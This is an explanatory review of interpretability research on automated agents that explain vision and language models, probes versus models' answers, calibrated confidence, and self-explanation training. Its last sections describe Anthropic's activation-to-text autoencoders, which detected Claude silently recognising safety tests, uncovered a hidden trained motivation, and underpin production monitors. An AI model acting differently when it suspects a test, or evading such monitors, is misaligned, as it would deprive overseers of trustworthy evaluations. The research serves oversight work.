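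The image tools cause other errors. The editor often fails to remove an object or removes the wrong one, and the generator may add a flag when asked for a bare flagpole. If MAIA does not notice, it attributes the activation to the image it requested, which was never made. Replacing the generator with a better one, DALL-E 3, improved the descriptions overall.

MAIA's results in 2024 also depended on the underlying model. The team tried two free alternatives, and one of them, Gemini 1.0 Pro, reported an activation for a picture of a cat that it had never generated. Later researchers have nonetheless adapted MAIA to smaller models. *AnyBottle* (2026) labels concepts by using MAIA with vision-language models that run locally, and prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds.

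### SAIA: checking the conclusion before reporting it

SAIA, the group's 2025 successor to MAIA, addresses MAIA's tendency to stop too soon. It looks for visual attributes that a vision model relies on when it should not, such as flowers when recognising a vase. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes how SAIA experiments much as MAIA does, but then tests its own conclusion. A separate language model writes prompts for two sets of pictures of the object, one with the suspected attribute and one without. If the vision model's scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA examines the exceptions and starts again. It can do this up to ten times, but usually stops after two to four rounds.

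To test SAIA, the researchers built 130 object recognisers with known faults, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from a beach. SAIA's conclusions predicted the recognisers' scores better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and underlying model. This measure favours SAIA because it resembles the check SAIA uses to improve its answers, but two other comparisons support the result. SAIA also beat the best of ten independent MAIA-style runs, chosen by the same measure. A language model that compared the conclusions with the true faults also favoured SAIA, though by less, preferring its conclusions about 60% of the time where the fault was strong.

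Faults involving two attributes were harder. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five recognisers that needed the two together, and in one of the five that needed either one. The MAIA-style agent never found both. On widely used models, SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues caution that the underlying model's priors still limit SAIA's hypotheses, and SAIA did worse on faults that contradicted common associations.

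### Do agents do better than a single pass?

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, including Andreas, Torralba and Rott Shaham, tested the approach most rigorously in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). They moved from vision models to circuits in language models. A circuit is the set of components that carry out a particular task. Most of these components are attention heads, which move information from one token to another. In the best-known example, GPT-2's task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

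The researchers chose six circuits that human experts had explained in published work. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 investigated each component. Its tools let it see which tokens a head attends to, read the head's intermediate results as predictions of the next word, and replace the head's output with the output from another prompt. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. The agent then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged whether its explanations matched the experts'.

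The agent agreed with the experts fairly often, but so did a baseline in which the same Claude model received one fixed batch of experimental results and wrote its explanation in a single pass. Being able to design experiments did not consistently improve the agent's performance.

Haklay and colleagues argue that the comparison with experts is unreliable. Some of the expert labels are doubtful. One head in Pythia-160M had the published label "previous-token head", but across 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When asked about the Mary-and-John circuit without any experiments, it listed individual heads with their published roles. The researchers would have missed this if they hadn't asked directly, because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and its explanations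 mostly avoided the published terms. For other circuits, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

Scoring the agent by its agreement with experts also ignores how it reached its answer. The agent wrote new prompts to test whether a head behaved the same way with other verbs, or with companies instead of people, which the single-pass system could not do. Haklay and colleagues consider this an advantage that their scores miss. They may be right, because the judge only had to choose which of two to seven published descriptions matched each explanation, so extra precision would not raise the score. But the results give no evidence that the additional experiments made the explanations more accurate.

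To find out whether Claude was using the experiments at all, the researchers corrupted them. They mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The data are intact when α is 0 and meaningless when it is 1. On the Mary-and-John circuit, accuracy hardly changed for moderate values of α, then fell substantially in both systems once α passed 0.7. If Claude had only recited the published answer, the noise would have made little difference, so memory cannot explain the whole result. Accuracy may have held steady at moderate noise because Claude's memory supplied what the noise obscured, or because enough of the original pattern survived for Claude to recognise it.

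### Grading without an expert's answer

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no expert. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model's output. One part of a head determines which tokens it attends to (KQ), and another determines what information it passes on (OV). The researchers swap each part separately and measure how far the model's next-word probabilities shift, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

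distance = ½ (√JSD after swapping KQ + √JSD after swapping OV)

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping puts nearby heads together. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other one. On the five circuits tested, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07 and the single-pass system's from −0.09 to 0.02, so both found some structure, but less than the experts did. On four of the five circuits, higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree more with the experts'.

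The measure makes it possible to choose the best of several runs without knowing the answer, but it covers only the groups. An agent that sorted the heads perfectly would get the same score even if it described every group wrongly.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, an independent team (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) instead used circuits with known answers that no model could have memorised from published work. They tested an agent called HyVE on 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow short programs, such as counting or sorting. The true role of each of the 163 components is known from the programs. The team left out the Mary-and-John task because models might have memorised it.

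With four different language models, HyVE assigned the right one of five broad roles to between 67% and 79% of components. Always choosing the most common role would give 44%. Its detailed descriptions were weaker, scoring from 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models' hypotheses usually followed from their observations, and most failures came when the models tried to test those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose designs were weaker.

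Without the testing stage, HyVE was less accurate at identifying what a whole circuit does, by 14 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 1 to 10 points with the other models. This is compatible with Haklay and colleagues' finding, because their single-pass system also received the results of causal interventions. The two studies suggest that interventions improve explanations, but it is still unproven that letting the agent choose them helps.

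A correct answer is also poor evidence that an agent tested anything. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified the circuits' tasks as accurately as HyVE did, but it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases and never loaded the network in four. Success on the small networks also did not guarantee success on a real one. Gemini had been the best of the four at identifying tasks, but on a ten-component arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B it described only one component correctly, while Claude described eight. Gemini often mistook a signal that accompanied the right answer for a cause of it. Khan and colleagues recommend accepting an agent's explanation only after a successful causal test, and keeping failed experiments visible for people to review.

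## Whether a model's statements match its internals

MILAN and MAIA describe a network from the outside. A language model can also describe itself, and researchers can check its descriptions against its internals. The group first studied a simpler kind of statement, the model's answers to factual questions.

### When a model's answer and a probe disagree

Given the question "Is Sting a police officer?", a language model may rate "yes" as more probable while a probe on its representations favours "no". Earlier studies had found probes slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. Some researchers likened this to lying, because they thought the model represented the truth but output something else.

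In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this interpretation on GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true-or-false statements (CREAK). For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the model's final representation to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also tried a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities.

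| Dataset | Model | Model's own answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

A probe can be more accurate than the model's answers on average and still be wrong in some cases where they disagree. Liu and colleagues distinguished three kinds of mismatch. In confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is uncertain. In heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the model on others. In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong. They took the last term from earlier work and did not mean that the models intend to mislead.

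Most mismatches were of the first two kinds. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", but the probe also made many errors there, and the models' answers were barely better than chance. Liu and colleagues tested only one prompt wording per experiment, and they suspect that a better one would change the CREAK results substantially.

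Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it rates at 70% are right 70% of the time. The probes came close to this on all three datasets, but GPT-J's own answers did so only on SciQ. The probes had also learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on such examples, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. So the probes' lead is weak evidence that the original model had the right answer and withheld it.

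These results are weak evidence about later models. Training a model to please users or pursue goals might lead it to mislead, but GPT2-XL and GPT-J were trained only to predict text. The questions were also short and factual. Liu and colleagues expected more complex mismatches in future models and offered their three categories as a way to sort them.

### Consistent answers and honest confidence

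The group has also tried to make models' answers more reliable. A language model can write an answer or judge a proposed one, and the two methods often favour different answers. The group's consensus game, from 2024, treats the two methods as partners in a game and needs no extra training. The player that writes is told to give either a correct or an incorrect answer, and the player that judges must guess which from the answer. An algorithm looks for strategies that neither player would gain by changing, while keeping both close to the model's original preferences, and uses them to rank the candidate answers.

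Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training instead. Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues had the model also state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, and used this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model's expected reward is highest when it states q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² increases with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic penalty common in statistics does not guarantee this. With that penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 for an answer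 that is certainly wrong and stated with no confidence.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, the average gap between a Qwen2.5-7B model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.03 after training with the new reward and 0.37 after training with the ordinary one. Accuracy was about the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.21 with the new reward, 0.46 with the ordinary one, and 0.40 before training. A calibrated model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, but does not explain how it reached an answer.

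### Training a model to explain its own computations

Self-explanation training aims at that harder goal. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first released November 2025), by the group and the AI research lab Transluce, used the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers in training. The researchers ran an experiment on a "target" model, wrote the result as a sentence, and trained an "explainer" model to produce that sentence without running the experiment. The target did not change during training, so "self-explanation" here means that a further-trained copy of a model explains the original.

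The paper's privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. Li and colleagues tested this by training different models to explain the same target model and comparing their accuracy on three tasks.

In the first task, the explainer had to describe what each feature encodes in Llama-3.1-8B, the target model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a representation down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. The explainer received a feature's direction, inserted into its prompt in place of a word's representation, and learned to write the feature's description from Neuronpedia, a public database.

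A language model then graded the explainers' descriptions of 1,550 new features against the database. The researchers also tested the explainers on whole representations. These had no reference descriptions, so the researchers scored each description by how well a second model could use it to predict activations, much as OpenAI had scored its neuron labels. Both scores are out of 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole representations |
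|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted conversion | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random conversion | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without explanation training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B beat the unrelated Qwen model and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but its close relatives did about as well on new features. The "conversion" in the table translates the target's representations into a form that the larger model can use. Initially fitting this conversion to match the two models' representations, instead of starting from random numbers, raised the larger model's score on whole representations from 12.6 to 33.8. Explainers also generally did better the more closely their representations resembled the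 target's. On this task, privileged access therefore seems to consist largely of a shared internal format, which close relatives also have.

A clearer exception occurred when the target was Gemma-2-9B. Its instruction-trained version scored 57.1, compared with 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues suggest that the abilities gained from instruction training outweighed the slight difference in representations.

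Self-explanation has the practical advantage of needing few examples. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

The second task was to predict the effect of changing an internal activation. Suppose the target is given "Paris is the capital of", and researchers replace part of its representation with the matching part from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. With Qwen3-8B as the target, a trained Qwen3-8B got both parts right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 5.0% for Qwen without the training.

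For the third task, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and asked what the target would answer without it. After training, Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Before training, Qwen was exactly right 8.9% of the time and predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, though the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer changed in about half.

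Qwen's lead was largest on this third task, but the task is the weakest evidence of access to internals. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, while Llama has to guess Qwen's mistakes. The second task is about a change inside the network, so Qwen's smaller lead of 10 points there is better evidence for the hypothesis.

### The case for introspection

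Belinda Li, first author of the self-explanation paper, argues for this approach in an essay. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, imagines a medical model that diagnoses acid reflux, and a doctor who wants to know why. Today an expert would need special tools to find out. Li would rather have the doctor ask the model, after training that makes its answers match its internals. (The essay's heading gives 2024, but its citation entry gives February 2026, and it discusses papers from 2025.)

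Li calls a model introspective if its self-explanations meet three conditions:

- They accurately describe its behaviour or mechanisms.
- They are causally linked to these, so that a change in one brings a change in the other. If developers train the medical model to defer less to its users, its explanations should change too.
- They are more accurate than another model could produce with the same resources and the same access to the first model's inputs and outputs. This rules out a model that merely runs itself several times and reports what happened, since an outsider could do the same.

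Li expects such models to need less training data and to be usable by non-experts. She also hopes to train models in the other direction, so that their behaviour comes to match their explanations. A user could then tell a model to ignore a patient's gender and expect it to comply more reliably than it does with ordinary prompting.

By Li's definition, introspective methods always outperform outside methods of the same scale, so the open question is how often real models meet that definition. She also says that many explanations are too obvious to be a useful test, because anyone can see that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of", and that explanation training may interfere with a model's other abilities.

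In Zewe's November 2026 profile, Andreas presented self-explanation as a possible alternative to "all these external tools". The group is more cautious in its papers. Li and colleagues write that in high-stakes uses, people must always check self-explanations against more rigorous methods. Those methods also supply the answers used in training, so self-explanation reduces the need for them but cannot remove it.

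### Imitation and inherited errors

The main objection is that a trained explanation may reflect its training data more than the model. One version is that the data may contain errors. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 experiment that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons, it found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. Méloux and colleagues argue that AI interpretability has the same problem, since many methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A model trained on such explanations would learn to repeat them.

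This matters most for feature descriptions, which, like the neuron labels discussed earlier, are another model's interpretations of examples. Li and colleagues examined the descriptions that scored zero and attributed only 27.7% of those scores to real mistakes by the explainer. The other causes included poor reference descriptions and errors by the grader. Llama's descriptions also predicted activations slightly better than the database's own, at 45.1 against 43.3, so Llama did not simply reproduce the errors in its training data. This objection applies less to the other two tasks, because their correct answers record what the target model did in an experiment.

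The other possibility is that the model learns what explanations usually look like without drawing on its own workings. *Introspective Coupling* (2026), by Zifan Carl Guo, Laura Ruis, Andreas and Belinda Li, all at MIT, tests this. Explanation training slightly changes a model's behaviour, so explanations collected beforehand go out of date. A model that only imitates should keep giving the old explanations, while one that reports on itself should describe its new behaviour.

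The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on fixed explanations of its original behaviour and limited how far that behaviour could drift:

loss = error on the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

They used three tasks. The first was the task with hints. In the second, the model judged people's conduct in stories from Reddit and had to report whether first-person or third-person framing affected its verdict. In the third, it had to report whether the user's stated role, such as fiction writer, affected whether it refused a request.

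With λ set to 1, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour better than the behaviour they had been trained on. When the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the current one 79% of the time for hints, 82% for the Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. With λ set to 0, the model's behaviour drifted further and the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

The model's explanations also adapted to new behaviour. The researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions without explaining any of them. It then predicted how its answers would change without the hint with 90.5% accuracy, while a version that had never seen these questions did so only at chance level. When the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another, the changes that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53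 in the model trained with λ at 0. The model seems to reuse much of the computation behind its answer when it explains that answer, which may be why its explanations adapted.

It is less clear when this happens. In one experiment on the hint task, Guo and colleagues replaced some explanations with random wrong ones, and the effect appeared only when at least 70% of all the explanations matched the model's current behaviour. But it also appeared when all the explanations came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even though these agreed with Qwen's original ones only 53% of the time. Accuracy fell from 88% with Qwen's explanations to 69% with Llama's. The researchers also report that varying the learning rate produced evidence against their account, and they call the account incomplete.

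This is good evidence against pure imitation, but only for questions about behaviour. A model can predict its answer to a shortened prompt by processing that prompt as usual. Guo and colleagues do not claim that it has complete access to its own computations. They trained and tested each model on a single kind of question, and they note that nobody yet knows whether explanations would stay accurate in a model that had learned to deceive.

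### Reading activations without reference answers

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do not require reference explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a target model. The first learns to turn one of the target's activations (here a whole list of numbers) into a text description, and the second learns to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

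As in Li and colleagues' experiments, a modified copy reads a fixed original, so the method may benefit from the same shared format. But the original model does not describe its own internals, and the descriptions cannot inherit errors from human or machine labels. They can still be wrong, because training directly rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a description that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Readers can catch such errors by checking the text, but a false description of the model's reasoning is harder to detect.

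Anthropic used the method to look for signs that its Claude models had recognised a safety test without saying so. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the descriptions mentioned being tested, though Claude never did. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the descriptions indicated that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems. The figure was below 1% for conversations with real users, so the method is unlikely to be producing this description everywhere. *Cognitive Dissonance* did not look for this kind of mismatch, which concerns the model's situation rather than the truth of a factual answer.

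In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated investigator had to identify the motivation without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The method writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute.

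Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. By December 2026, the company was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that such tools are becoming more urgent because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The team considers the tools useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.
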